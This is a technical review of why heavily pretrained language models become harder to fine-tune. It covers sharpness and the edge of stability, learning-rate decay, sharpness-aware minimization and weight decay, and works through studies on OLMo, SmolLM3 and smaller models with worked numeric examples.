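The second-order estimate describes only the loss on old text, so it doesn't directly predict how well a model learns new facts. If forgetting must stay below a certain level, though, a sharper model may learn less because its weights can't move as far. At a fixed learning rate, the estimate gives no reason to expect a late checkpoint to learn less.

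### The edge of stability

Curvature also limits how large a training step can be. On the single-weight bowl, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to

(1 − ηa) × x

Each step brings the weight closer to the bottom if ηa, the learning rate times the curvature, is less than 2. Above 2, the weight jumps over the bottom and lands further away on the other side. At a learning rate of 0.1, the highest stable curvature is therefore 20. With a curvature of 15, a weight that starts at 1 moves to −0.5 and then to 0.25. With a curvature of 25, it moves to −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.4.

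Stable training should therefore require a sharpness below 2/η. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that when networks are trained by plain gradient descent, sharpness rises to about 2/η and then stays close to that value, while the loss continues to fall unevenly. They call the rise "progressive sharpening" and the state after it the "edge of stability". They could not explain why sharpness rises. *Self-Stabilization* (2022) describes the rise more precisely: for most of training, the steps that lower the loss also raise the sharpness.

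Lowering the learning rate tenfold raises the limit on sharpness tenfold, from 200 at a rate of 0.01 to 2,000 at 0.001. Cohen and colleagues tested this by training a network at 0.01 until its sharpness reached 200, then cutting the rate by a third. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit of 300.

If language models behave the same way, learning-rate decay makes them more fragile by letting them become sharper. Training on more tokens at a constant learning rate would also make them more fragile, but only until sharpness reaches the limit. The rounding damage in SmolLM3 fits this prediction, since it rose early in training and then stayed nearly level until the learning rate began to fall.

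The theory also predicts that late checkpoints will learn facts poorly at high learning rates but about normally at low ones, which is what Kim and colleagues found. In their main test of the last OLMo 1B checkpoint, the tenfold jump in learning rate would lower the sharpness limit under plain gradient descent from about 50,000 to 5,000. A model close to its old limit would then be about ten times too sharp, so its first steps would overshoot and raise the loss until the weights reached a flatter region. A lower rate would avoid this, and a longer warmup would reduce it.

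### Why the limit is less certain for language models

Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown conclusively that language models follow this pattern. Cohen and colleagues used plain gradient descent on all the training data at every step, whereas language models are trained using AdamW on a small batch at each step, with most of the text used only once.

Because Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, stability depends on the curvature after a similar division. The highest value of this adjusted curvature is the preconditioned sharpness. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, found that in training with full batches it settles at about

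(2 + 2β) / ((1 − β) × η)

where β controls how slowly the running average of gradients changes. With β at 0.9, this is 38/η. The limit is still ten times higher at a tenth of the rate.

However, it does not limit the ordinary sharpness, which usually kept rising in their experiments. Suppose a weight has a curvature of 1,000 and a typical gradient of 10, so its adjusted curvature is 1,000 / 10 = 100. If the curvature and the gradient both grow fourfold, the ordinary curvature rises to 4,000 but the adjusted curvature is still 100. In a run where the researchers kept the divisors fixed, the ordinary sharpness mostly stopped rising too. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) also concludes that ordinary sharpness can keep rising under Adam.

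This weakens the argument about learning-rate decay, because the damage from random noise depends on ordinary curvature. The stability limit alone can't rule out that a model trained with Adam becomes more fragile even at a constant learning rate.

Weight decay barely changes the limit. Kalra and colleagues calculated that it replaces 2/η with 2/η minus the weight-decay strength. At a learning rate of 0.0004 and a strength of 0.1, the limit falls from 5,000 to 4,999.9. They also trained GPT-style language models with AdamW and a warmup-stable-decay schedule. Preconditioned sharpness fell during warmup, stayed at the limit while the learning rate was constant, and rose during the decay. These results support the theory better than the earlier experiments on small image classifiers because the optimizer and the kind of data are close to those used for large language models.

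Small batches complicate the picture because they make each step noisier. With them, sharpness no longer settles at a particular value, although larger steps and smaller batches tend to keep it lower. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, argue that late in pretraining the important quantity is the learning rate divided by the batch size. It sets a noise level τ, and training is most likely to end up in the basin (the region around a low point of the loss) with the smallest value of

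loss at the bottom + τ × ½ × sum of the logarithms of the curvatures

Suppose a narrow basin has a loss of 2.0 and half the sum of its curvatures is 10, while a wider basin has a loss of 2.1 and a half-sum of 5. Each basin's total is its loss plus the noise level times its half-sum. At a noise level of 0.01, the narrow basin has the lower total, 2.10 against 2.15. At 0.05, the wide basin does, 2.35 against 2.50. Lowering the learning rate reduces the noise, which lets training settle in a deeper but sharper basin.

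Zhou and colleagues tested this on models with up to 170 million weights. Dividing the learning rate by 16 gave almost the same loss curve as making the batch 16 times larger, or as dividing the rate by four and making the batch four times larger. Dividing the rate by four with the batch unchanged gave a different curve. If fragility follows the same rule, a developer who keeps the learning rate constant but increases the batch size would still get a more fragile model. The experiments compared the loss and its shape around the weights, and did not include fine-tuning.

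Their results also count against the idea that sharpness always grows with more tokens. Sharpness fell early in training, and late in training, at a constant learning rate, small batches moved the model towards wider basins. Kalra and colleagues also found an early fall in OLMo 2 7B, but sharpness then rose steadily while the learning rate was decaying. The two studies conflict only if the additional tokens, rather than the lower learning rate, caused that later rise.

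### Features learned one after another

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer and colleagues theorize that the amount of training is enough to make a model fragile. They study a two-layer linear network that learns a fixed linear rule for turning inputs into outputs. This rule can be split into independent features, each with its own strength. If the weights start close to zero, the network learns the features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the pretraining loss by σ².

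The network stores each feature as a product of two factors, one in each layer, and both have size √σ. Each factor multiplies any noise in the other, so stronger features suffer more damage. When the network learns one more feature, its expected loss after noise changes by

2dγ²σ − σ²

where d is the number of inputs and γ is the strength of the noise. For a feature half as strong, the damage is half as large but the benefit only a quarter. Features learned late are therefore the most likely to cost more than they contribute. In the invented example below, 2dγ² equals 2, and the last column leaves out a constant that is the same in every row.

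| Newest feature's strength | Loss before noise | Damage from noise | Loss after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.25 | 16 | 33.25 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 24 | **25.25** |
| 1 | 0.25 | 26 | 26.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 27 | 27.00 |

The base model improves with each feature it learns, but after noise is added, the model that stopped at two features performs best. Springer and colleagues prove that such an inflection point always exists if the noise is strong enough relative to the weakest feature. If the noise is weaker, every feature remains worth learning.

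Their results for fine-tuning need more assumptions. The new task must use the same features as pretraining, but at different strengths. Fine-tuning must use small steps and large batches and continue until the network is close to its final state. Under these assumptions, each learned feature moves to its new strength. An unlearned feature stays at zero, because the gradient for each of its factors is proportional to the other factor.

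Under these assumptions, every additional pretrained feature increases the damage that fine-tuning does to the pretraining task, an effect called progressive sensitivity. Catastrophic overtraining requires a larger mismatch between the two tasks. If the new task needs all the late features at more than four times their pretraining strength, each of them makes the fine-tuned model worse at the pretraining task, and overtraining is unavoidable. A factor of two is enough in the ideal case, and four leaves a margin for approximation errors. If the new task doesn't need a feature, fine-tuning erases it, and the model is no worse off than if it had never learned it.

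Regularization, in this case a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, can delay the inflection point. With a penalty of strength λ, a learned feature ends at

(new strength + λ × old strength) / (1 + λ)

The next table follows one feature that has strength 1 in pretraining and 4.5 in the new task.

| | Final strength | Squared error, old task | Squared error, new task |
|---|---|---|---|
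| Not learned in pretraining | 0 | 1.00 | 20.25 |
| Learned, no penalty | 4.5 | 12.25 | 0 |
| Learned, λ = 1 | 2.75 | 3.06 | 3.06 |
| Learned, λ = 3 | 1.875 | 0.77 | 6.89 |

Without a penalty, learning this feature in pretraining makes the final model much worse at the old task. With a penalty of λ = 3, learning it slightly improves performance on the old task, but the model no longer fits the new task well. Springer and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds in general. The formal statement in their appendix reverses the order of the inflection points, but the proof supports the claim in the main text.

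Pretraining in this theory uses infinitely small steps throughout, so learning-rate decay plays no part. Each new feature raises the average curvature by itself, so a network can, in principle, become more fragile without decay. It is unclear whether this mechanism matters much in a language model, because the model's features interact and fine-tuning rarely runs to convergence.

For new learning, the theory predicts the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found at high rates. Without a penalty, a network with more pretrained features always fits the new task at least as well as one with fewer, as the last column of the table illustrates. The theory doesn't cover completely new facts, because under its assumptions a feature that starts at zero can never be learned in fine-tuning.

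### Large steps and unneeded features

Springer and colleagues' linear model can't explain why the fine-tuning learning rate affects forgetting even among runs that learn the new task equally well. Rofin and colleagues show how this can happen in a two-layer diagonal network with 100 possible features, where each feature's weight is the product of two numbers, u × v. The pretrained network uses features 23 to 66 and the new task needs features 0 to 45, so features 46 to 66 are useful only for the old task.

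The new task has fewer training examples than there are features, so many different sets of weights fit it perfectly. For example, if two weights only need to add up to 3, then 3 and 0 fit as well as 1 and 2, but the zero erases a feature. Rofin and colleagues trained the network with small batches until its training loss was close to zero. With small steps, it stayed close to its pretrained weights and kept more of the unneeded features, which large steps greatly weakened. Earlier theory suggests this is because large steps have an effect similar to starting from smaller weights, which leads to solutions with fewer active features.

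Sharpness at the start of fine-tuning also mattered. Of two runs with the same learning rate, the network forgot more in the one where it spent more time in sharp regions. In such a network, sharpness can differ even when the predictions are identical. If a weight is the product of two factors, u and v, a weight of 1 could be 1 × 1 or 10 × 0.1. The sum of the curvatures for the two factors is proportional to u² + v², which is about 50 times as large in the second case. Watts and colleagues likewise warn that sharpness can depend on how a network represents the same function, so a sharper model is not necessarily more fragile.

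To see whether language models behave similarly, Rofin and colleagues measured how much each of the first 100 fine-tuning steps changed OLMo 1B's internal representations of text. The change grew roughly in proportion to the step size, but the improvement on the new data grew more slowly. Suppose a small step lowers the loss by 1 and changes the representations by 1, while a step twice as large lowers the loss by only 1.5 and changes them by 2. Lowering the loss by 3 then takes either three small steps, which change the representations by a total of 3, or two large ones, which change them by a total of 4.

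Starting from a later checkpoint had much the same effect as taking a larger step. Later checkpoints more often overshot the point of lowest loss along a step, and their representations changed faster. Overshooting would make a late checkpoint learn facts less well at a high learning rate, but at a low rate its greater responsiveness might even help. The diagonal network fits the new task almost perfectly with either step size, so it predicts more forgetting but no difference in learning.

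### A fixed capacity

A simpler explanation is that the model runs out of capacity. A fixed number of weights can store only a limited amount of information, and longer pretraining uses more of that capacity. For example, a linear model with 100 weights can satisfy up to 100 independent equations exactly. If it already satisfies 60 from pretraining, it can satisfy 40 new ones without changing any old answers. If it already satisfies 95, it can satisfy only five new ones, and a sixth may force an error in an old or new answer.

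In its strongest form, this argument applies to every optimizer and learning rate. Once a model has no free capacity, it must lose old information to store anything new. The argument would explain why the damage from rounding depends on the number of tokens per weight, and why OLMo 1B showed catastrophic overtraining but the 7B model did not. It is compatible with the curvature theories. In the linear example, the directions in which the weights can move without changing any old answer are flat, and each equation the model learns removes one of them.

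Rofin and colleagues object that capacity can't be the whole explanation, because forgetting also depends on the learning rate. They fine-tuned four 1B models (OLMo, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on Anthropic-HH at a range of learning rates. At the same training loss, models trained at higher rates scored lower on general benchmarks. Capacity was identical in each comparison, so something about the training process caused the difference.

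Two models with equal training loss may not have learned the same amount, though. One could have memorized individual answers while the other learned general habits, and memorizing might take more capacity. The results for the last OLMo 1B checkpoint are harder to reconcile with a model that has run out of capacity. When Kim and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 0.0004 to 0.0001, the checkpoint learned more of the invented facts and forgot less. A model limited only by capacity could not have improved in both ways, so this checkpoint had not reached its limit at the higher rate.

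Capacity could still limit the best trade-off between learning and forgetting that a model can reach with ideal training. If so, late checkpoints should learn fewer facts for a given amount of forgetting, even with a well-chosen learning rate. The extra forgetting of the last OLMo 1B checkpoint at a learning rate of 0.0001 is consistent with this. But a full model that keeps its old knowledge should also learn less, and this checkpoint learned no less than the earliest one. The test may have included too little new text to reach the capacity of a model with a billion weights.

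## Experiments that change the learning rate, optimizer or weight decay of pretraining

Models of the same size, pretrained on the same number of tokens, can still differ in how well they fine-tune and how much they forget, so token count can't fully explain these problems. In controlled experiments, models scored higher after fine-tuning, or forgot less, when researchers shortened or skipped learning-rate decay, raised the peak learning rate, used an optimizer that avoids sharp regions of the loss, or strengthened weight decay. The improvements were large in models with fewer than 200 million parameters and mostly modest in models with 1 billion or more. None of the five main studies tested how well models learn new facts.

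| Study | What varies in pretraining | Largest model | Measured afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rofin and colleagues | nothing; they compare released checkpoints | 8B | sharpness, and accuracy lost in fine-tuning |
| Yano and colleagues | learning-rate decay | 8B | scores after instruction fine-tuning |
| Watts and colleagues | optimizer, peak rate, length of decay | 150M, plus mid-training of a 1B model | forgetting at equal fine-tuning loss |
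| Han and colleagues | weight decay | 4B | score on the fine-tuned task |
| Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues | peak rate, schedule, weight decay, averaging | 160M, plus one check at 7B | damage from rounding |

### Sharpness rises when the decay begins

Calculating true sharpness takes too much compute for a model with billions of weights, so Rofin and colleagues used a stand-in. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to every weight and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. In a Pythia model with 14 million weights, which is small enough for both to be calculated, the stand-in closely followed the true value throughout pretraining.

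In checkpoints from five released models, sharpness grew as the learning rate fell. SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B are the most informative cases because both used a warmup-stable-decay schedule. Their sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. SmolLM3's forgetting jumped at the same point, as did the distance between the internal representations of the base and fine-tuned models.

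The number of tokens doesn't easily explain the timing, since the developers chose when to start decaying the learning rate. But developers often also change the data mix at that point. Rofin and colleagues tried to settle the matter by continuing SmolLM3's pretraining. Starting from a checkpoint late in the constant phase, they trained for 2,000 more steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the last 1,000 steps. Sharpness changed in about the same way in both runs and seemed to decrease slightly.

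They suggest that this failed because they used a different dataset from the original one and because 2,000 steps were probably too few. The decay in their run covered about 2 billion tokens, compared with roughly a trillion in SmolLM3's own pretraining. The 2,000 steps took more than 50 hours on four GPUs, and they stopped there. Although they state in a heading that sharpening causes catastrophic overtraining, they write in their limitations that they can't claim a causal link between decay and sharpness.

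Much of the missing evidence comes from controlled runs with smaller models. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160M model on 100 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, and at five points they started a branch in which the rate decayed. Average curvature stayed level in the main run and rose abruptly in the branches. Early in the constant phase, the highest curvature rose for a while but the other leading curvatures stayed low, whereas all of the 25 largest rose during decay. This difference matters because rounding and random noise disturb the weights in many directions at once.

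Yano and colleagues made a similar comparison with 1B models. Average curvature ended up two to three times as high in models with learning-rate decay as in a model without it, on both pretraining text and instruction data. Decay therefore makes language models sharper, at least up to 1B. This comparison doesn't show whether the extra sharpness causes the extra forgetting, which the experiments with sharpness-aware optimizers address.

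### Why late checkpoints can be called more plastic

Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as "more prone to learning new and forgetting old features". This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' main result because the two groups use "plasticity" differently. Kim and colleagues measured how much a model had improved by the end of training, whereas Rofin and colleagues mean how strongly it responds to each step.

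A model can respond more strongly and still learn less if the steps are too large. The table gives an invented example with a single weight and a bowl-shaped loss. It lists the change in the loss on the new data after one step of gradient descent.

| Curvature | Learning rate 0.1 | Learning rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | falls 19% | falls 75% |
| 3 | falls 51% | falls 75% |
| 4.5 | falls 70% | rises 56% |

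The sharpest model learns fastest at the low learning rate, but at the high rate it overshoots so far that it gets worse. Kim and colleagues' results for the last OLMo 1B checkpoint follow the same pattern.

The claim that late checkpoints learn more readily has less support than the claim that they forget more. Rofin and colleagues base the first claim on how the loss changes along individual training steps. They omit held-out performance on the new task from their main analysis because they want to compare models that fit the fine-tuning data equally well. For the same reason, they say they can't advise how to balance forgetting against fine-tuned performance.

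Higher fine-tuning learning rates caused more forgetting at the same training loss, so the practical advice is to use the lowest rate that does not harm performance on the new task. Low rates can also hide the fragility of a late checkpoint.

Some of the forgetting at high learning rates may also be temporary. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that a model's earlier performance collapses during fine-tuning on new facts, then partly recovers once the model has learned them. Higher learning rates deepen the collapse, but part of the extra drop also reverses. Rofin and colleagues compared pretraining checkpoints after only 500 steps of fine-tuning, so a similar recovery could have reduced the differences later. But they trained on general instructions, where it is unclear whether the same recovery happens. In their longer runs on the Tülu 3 instruction dataset, forgetting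 rose rapidly at first and then changed little.

### Pretraining without decay

The simplest way to avoid the effects of learning-rate decay is to keep the rate constant after warmup. Yano and colleagues pretrained 1B and 8B models with the Llama 3 design, using seven learning-rate schedules for each size. One kept the rate at its peak of 0.0003. The other six were cosine, linear and warmup-stable-decay schedules, each run once with decay to zero and once with decay to a tenth of the peak. The team then fine-tuned every model on the Tülu 3 instructions and averaged its scores on AlpacaEval (instruction following), TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) and MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects).

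They repeated the comparison with mid-training and with much longer pretraining. The table compares the models that never decayed with the best decayed model in each column. Lower losses and higher scores are better.

| Model and training | Loss before fine-tuning | Score before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 350 billion tokens | +0.071 | −1.7 | **+0.3** |
| 8B, 500 billion tokens | +0.127 | −0.8 | **+1.1** |
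| 1B, with mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | **+0.8** |
| 8B, with mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | **+1.1** |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | **+0.7** |
| 1B, 2 trillion, then 500 billion in mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | **+1.4** |

(The paper lists 500 billion tokens for the 8B model, but its number of steps and batch size multiply to about a trillion.)

In all six comparisons, the model without decay was worse before fine-tuning and better afterwards. That consistency is more convincing than any single row. For example, the gain of 0.3 points for the first 1B model is well within the spread of the six decayed models, which scored between 53.1 and 54.1. However, comparing against the best decayed model is a strict test. Against the average of all six, the gain is about 1 point at 1B and 1.5 at 8B.

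The gains are uneven across the three tests. For the first 1B model, nearly all of the advantage over the best decayed model came from TruthfulQA. On MMLU, the test closest to factual knowledge, some decayed models scored higher than the model without decay at both sizes, with 36.7 against 35.9 at 1B and 43.7 against 42.7 at 8B. With 2 trillion tokens, the model without decay scored slightly higher on MMLU, with 34.5 against 34.2. These results give little reason to think that omitting decay helps a fine-tuned model with facts.

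Yano and colleagues chose the fine-tuning learning rate for each model by its AlpacaEval score. The first 1B model without decay did best at 0.0003 and all six decayed ones at 0.0001, as the sharpness explanation would predict. Across the seven 1B models, sharpness correlated with the score after fine-tuning at −0.71, but this is only weak support because there are so few models.

**Mid-training**

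Mid-training allows a cleaner comparison, because two models can start from the same pretrained weights and use the same new data. Yano and colleagues took the 8B model pretrained at a constant learning rate and mid-trained it twice, once keeping the rate constant and once lowering it to zero. The model with the decayed rate was 2.1 points better than the other before fine-tuning and 2.5 points worse afterwards. At 1B, it was 0.1 points better before and 0.8 worse after.

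Differences are larger when the learning rate has fallen during pretraining. The most conventional combination, a cosine schedule followed by further decay in mid-training, finished 5.2 points behind the model whose rate never decayed at 8B, and 4.5 points behind at 1B. Greater fragility is probably not the main reason, because the 8B cosine model was already 8 points behind before fine-tuning. It scored 36 percent on school mathematics, compared with 53 percent for the model without decay. It had started mid-training at a tenth of the peak rate, so it had probably learned less from the mathematics in the new data. Comparisons of later performance therefore include the effects of learning rates that are too low as well as those that are too high.

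**Longer pretraining at a constant rate**

The two 1B models trained without decay also allow a rough comparison between token counts, which Yano and colleagues do not make. Before fine-tuning, the model trained on 2 trillion tokens had a higher average benchmark score than the one trained on 350 billion (60.7 against 58.0). After fine-tuning, it scored lower on TruthfulQA (38.7 against 43.4) and MMLU (34.5 against 35.9). Taken at face value, this would mean that catastrophic overtraining can occur without any learning-rate decay.

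The comparison has serious weaknesses, though. The longer run used batches four times as large, which may affect sharpness much as a lower learning rate does, according to Zhou and colleagues' experiments. The longer-trained model also has a higher validation loss (2.63 against 2.43) despite doing better on benchmarks, which suggests that the two runs used different validation text and perhaps different training text. Repeating both runs with the same data and batch size would show whether extra tokens do any damage at a constant learning rate.

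### Higher peaks, shorter decays and averaged weights

Developers who want the lower loss from learning rate decay can still shorten the decay. Watts and colleagues pretrained 60M-parameter models on 192 billion tokens with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, varied the share of training spent on decay, and then fine-tuned the models on StarCoder, a collection of computer code. A 20 percent decay gave the best base model of the lengths they tried, but the shortest decay, 5 percent, gave the best trade-off between learning code and keeping old abilities.

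Every run used the same number of tokens and ended at a tenth of its peak learning rate, but the time spent at reduced rates ranged from about 10 billion tokens with the shortest decay to 38 billion with the 20 percent decay. Time at low rates can therefore make a model more fragile even when the total number of tokens is the same. This may account for part of the effect that Springer and colleagues attributed to extra tokens in their experiments with small models.

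A higher peak learning rate had a similar benefit. The best base model used a peak of 0.0003, but the trade-off kept improving up to 0.003, the highest rate Watts and colleagues tried. This held for both cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules. With warmup-stable-decay, the final rate rises with the peak, so the experiment can't show whether the peak or the final rate matters more.

The peak learning rate also complicates their comparison of models trained on different numbers of tokens. They chose the peak that gave the lowest validation loss, which was lower for longer runs. For the 60M models, it fell from 0.001 at 12 billion tokens to 0.0003 at 192 billion. Since a higher peak reduces forgetting when the number of tokens is fixed, some of the extra forgetting in their longest runs may come from the lower peak. Springer and colleagues avoided this problem by using a peak of 0.0003 throughout.

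Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that 160M models trained with higher peak learning rates also suffered less damage when their weights were rounded. The two models with peaks of 0.001 and 0.003 had similar losses before rounding, so the higher peak did not appear to make the unrounded model worse. Rounding moved the weights further in models with higher rates, but the loss around those weights was flat enough that the damage was still smaller.

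They also tested whether averaging checkpoints could replace learning rate decay. At a constant high rate, the weights keep jumping around a good solution, which raises the loss, while decay lets them settle. Averaging several recent checkpoints cancels much of the jumping without lowering the rate. In a 160M model trained on 100 billion tokens, averaging gave a better model than any single constant-rate checkpoint, but not as good as one trained with decay. After the weights were rounded to 3 bits, however, the averaged model had a lower loss than all the decayed ones.

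Averaging may therefore provide part of the benefit of decay without the sharpness. In the released OLMo 1B, an average of checkpoints also outperformed the final one, both before and after rounding. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured the damage from rounding and did not fine-tune the averaged models. Someone who wants to teach OLMo 1B new facts could test an averaged checkpoint with little extra work.

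### Sharpness-aware minimization

Changing the learning rate affects many things besides sharpness. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is more direct, because it trains the model to have a low loss at nearby weights as well as at its current ones. In the version that Watts and colleagues used, each training step goes as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient on a batch of text.
2. Temporarily move the weights uphill along this gradient, by a total distance of ρ = 0.05.
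3. Calculate the gradient again at the new position.
4. Return to the original weights and use the second gradient for a normal AdamW update.

Suppose a narrow valley has a lowest loss of 2.00 and a curvature of 20, while a wide valley has a lowest loss of 2.01 and a curvature of 1. Ordinary training favors the narrow valley because its lowest loss is lower. But within 0.05 of the bottom, the loss reaches 2.025 in the narrow valley and only 2.011 in the wide one, so SAM favors the wide valley.

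**Small models**

Watts and colleagues compared SAM with AdamW in models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights. They gave both optimizers the learning rate that was best for AdamW, so any bias from this choice favors AdamW. After 192 billion tokens of pretraining, fine-tuning a 60M AdamW model on StarCoder raised its loss on pretraining text by 0.5, while the loss of an equally well fine-tuned SAM model rose by only 0.1. SAM's advantage was also large for MusicPile, a collection of texts about music, and smallest for the Tülu 3 instructions, perhaps because these resemble the pretraining text.

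The difference between SAM and AdamW grew with the number of pretraining tokens. This could be because SAM learns more slowly, so a SAM model resembles an AdamW model from earlier in training. To test this, Watts and colleagues compared base models with equal pretraining loss. For each model, they selected the run that forgot least among those that had learned the new task well enough. The SAM models still forgot less than the AdamW models.

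This check is also some of the best evidence for catastrophic overtraining in small models, because it does not depend on one shared fine-tuning rate. On code, music and one mathematics dataset, AdamW models began to end up worse on old text once their pretraining loss had fallen to about 3.43, even with the most favorable fine-tuning run. The SAM models kept improving over the whole range tested.

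SAM models were flatter in the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights. Watts and colleagues attribute the reduced forgetting to this flatness rather than to smaller weight changes. Because SAM changed neither the number of tokens nor the learning-rate schedule, this is the strongest evidence that sharpness itself contributes to forgetting. It is not proof, because SAM could also have changed other properties of the network.

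**OLMo 2 1B**

Each SAM step computes two gradients, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Watts and colleagues found that using SAM only while the learning rate decays keeps much of the benefit. If the decay takes up a tenth of the run, this adds about 10 percent to the computation.

They tested this approach on OLMo 2 1B, starting from its checkpoint after 4 trillion tokens. From that checkpoint, they did two separate mid-training runs of 50 billion tokens each, one with AdamW and one with SAM. The two models scored almost the same, averaging 43.2 and 42.9 on ten benchmarks. They then fine-tuned both on four datasets and compared runs with equal fine-tuning loss.

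| Further change | Reduction in forgetting or damage with SAM |
|---|---|
| MetaMath (mathematics problems) | 31% |
| StackMathQA (mathematics questions) | 22% |
| Tülu 3 (instructions) | 35% |
| MusicPile (music) | none |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 40% |

The paper reports an improvement on all four fine-tuning datasets in one passage, but in its conclusion it reports none on MusicPile. This exception matters here because MusicPile probably comes closest of the four to teaching a model about a new subject, and it was one of the two most favorable cases in the small models.

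The percentages also look larger than the differences in score. Rounding reduced the AdamW model's average by 4.3 points, to 38.9, and left the SAM model at 40.6. About four fifths of this 1.7-point advantage came from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, where the AdamW model's score fell from 44.0 to 21.6 and the SAM model's from 42.5 to 35.2. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the AdamW model lost 4.9 points and the SAM model lost 3.4, so SAM helped the model keep known facts, but much less than it helped with mathematics.

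The 1B experiment began after 4 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining, so its results show that the last 50 billion tokens strongly affect how fragile the finished model is. Developers would therefore not need to repeat all of pretraining to make a model less fragile. The experiment doesn't show how much more SAM would help at this size if it were used throughout pretraining.

**Other optimizers**

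Researchers are also trying to reduce the compute that sharpness-aware training needs. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) choose the uphill direction from the previous step's gradient, so each step needs only one new gradient. They combine this with Muon, an optimizer that several recent open models use in place of AdamW. Muon updates each table of weights as a unit, with equal strength in all the directions that recent gradients contain. Their language-model tests used very small models, including Pythia 70M.

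Muon alone does not clearly solve the problem. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) compared models that used either Muon or AdamW for both pretraining and fine-tuning. Muon gave a much better trade-off between learning and forgetting on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Its trade-off was slightly better on code and slightly worse on mathematics, although the Muon model had been clearly better on all three before fine-tuning. In the same paper, models forgot less when fine-tuning used the same optimizer as pretraining. An experiment that changes only the pretraining optimizer can therefore make the new optimizer look worse than it is.

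### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay is usually set to 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.0004, this shrinks each weight by 0.004 percent per step, while a setting of 1.0 would shrink it by 0.04 percent. Weight decay is a separate setting from learning-rate decay, despite the similar name.

Han and colleagues pretrained models with different strengths of weight decay, using either 20 or 140 tokens per parameter. They then fine-tuned the models on six sets of reasoning problems, in subjects that included mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension.

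| Model | Tokens per weight | Best strength for pretraining loss | Best strength after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 design, 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 design, 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 design, 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 design, 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 design, 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In every case, fine-tuned performance was best when the pretraining weight decay was above the usual 0.1. In all but one case, the best weight decay was also higher than the one that gave the lowest pretraining loss. The exception was the 4B model, for which Han and colleagues tried only 0, 0.1 and 1.0.

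The conflict is clearest in the longest-trained models. Raising the strength from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the pretraining loss from 2.61 to 2.71 and lowered accuracy on general benchmarks from 61 to 56 percent, but after fine-tuning, the model trained with 1.0 did noticeably better on the reasoning problems than the one trained with 0.1. A strength of 0.3 was a better compromise, with a loss of 2.62, an accuracy of 60 percent and the best results after fine-tuning.

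The benefit of stronger weight decay in pretraining does not seem to be explained by a poorly chosen fine-tuning rate. For the 1B OLMo design at 20 tokens per weight, Han and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay of fine-tuning on two of the datasets. Stronger weight decay in pretraining helped even when each model used its own best fine-tuning settings. But the highest fine-tuning rate they tried was 0.00006, so the experiment provides little evidence about the high rates at which late checkpoints do worst.

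Stronger weight decay also protects old abilities less than SAM does. With stronger weight decay, models that did better on the new tasks sometimes lost more accuracy on general benchmarks, whereas SAM reduced forgetting at the same level of new learning.

Han and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the benefit, though they note that these are correlations. With stronger weight decay, a simple classifier could more easily read the topic or sentiment of a text from the model's internal representations, the attention layers used fewer independent directions, and the difference between the loss on training text and on unseen text was smaller. None of the three is a measure of sharpness, so weight decay may improve plasticity in a different way from a higher learning rate. However, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that stronger weight decay reduced damage from rounding in models with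 similar losses, though less than a higher learning rate did.

It is uncertain whether the benefit would carry over to heavily trained models. OLMo 1B began to do worse after fine-tuning once it had been pretrained on about 2,500 tokens per weight, nearly 18 times the longest training in these experiments. The best strength fell from 1.0 at 20 tokens per weight to 0.3 at 140, and Han and colleagues think it may continue to fall. The learning-rate schedule also changed between the two, from cosine to warmup-stable-decay, so longer training may not be the only cause of the drop.

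### No direct test of new facts

None of these five studies taught the same new facts to models with different pretraining settings. Han and colleagues describe plasticity as the ability to learn new knowledge, and two of their datasets contain medical questions. But those questions also test reasoning and the use of an answer format, and the model may already have had the knowledge they require. Yano and colleagues fine-tuned on instructions, so their MMLU scores mainly reflect knowledge from pretraining. The rounding experiments involve no new learning.

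The study by Watts and colleagues has the most relevant design. A model that forgets less than another at every level of new learning can also learn more before reaching a given amount of forgetting. A flatter model might therefore learn more facts when the user must protect its old abilities. But the result may not hold for facts, because a model can lower its loss on code or mathematics by learning a style or a method, and because there was no benefit on MusicPile at 1B.

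Öncel and colleagues tested how well a model learns recent facts at different learning rates, but they varied the rate of further training, not pretraining. They trained Gemma 3 1B on new web pages at nine rates from 0.000001 to 0.0003. Up to a threshold, the model answered questions about the news better after training at higher rates, especially questions about events after its original training. The best rate for general benchmarks was different. A comparison of pretraining schedules that used only one rate for further training could therefore favor the wrong model.

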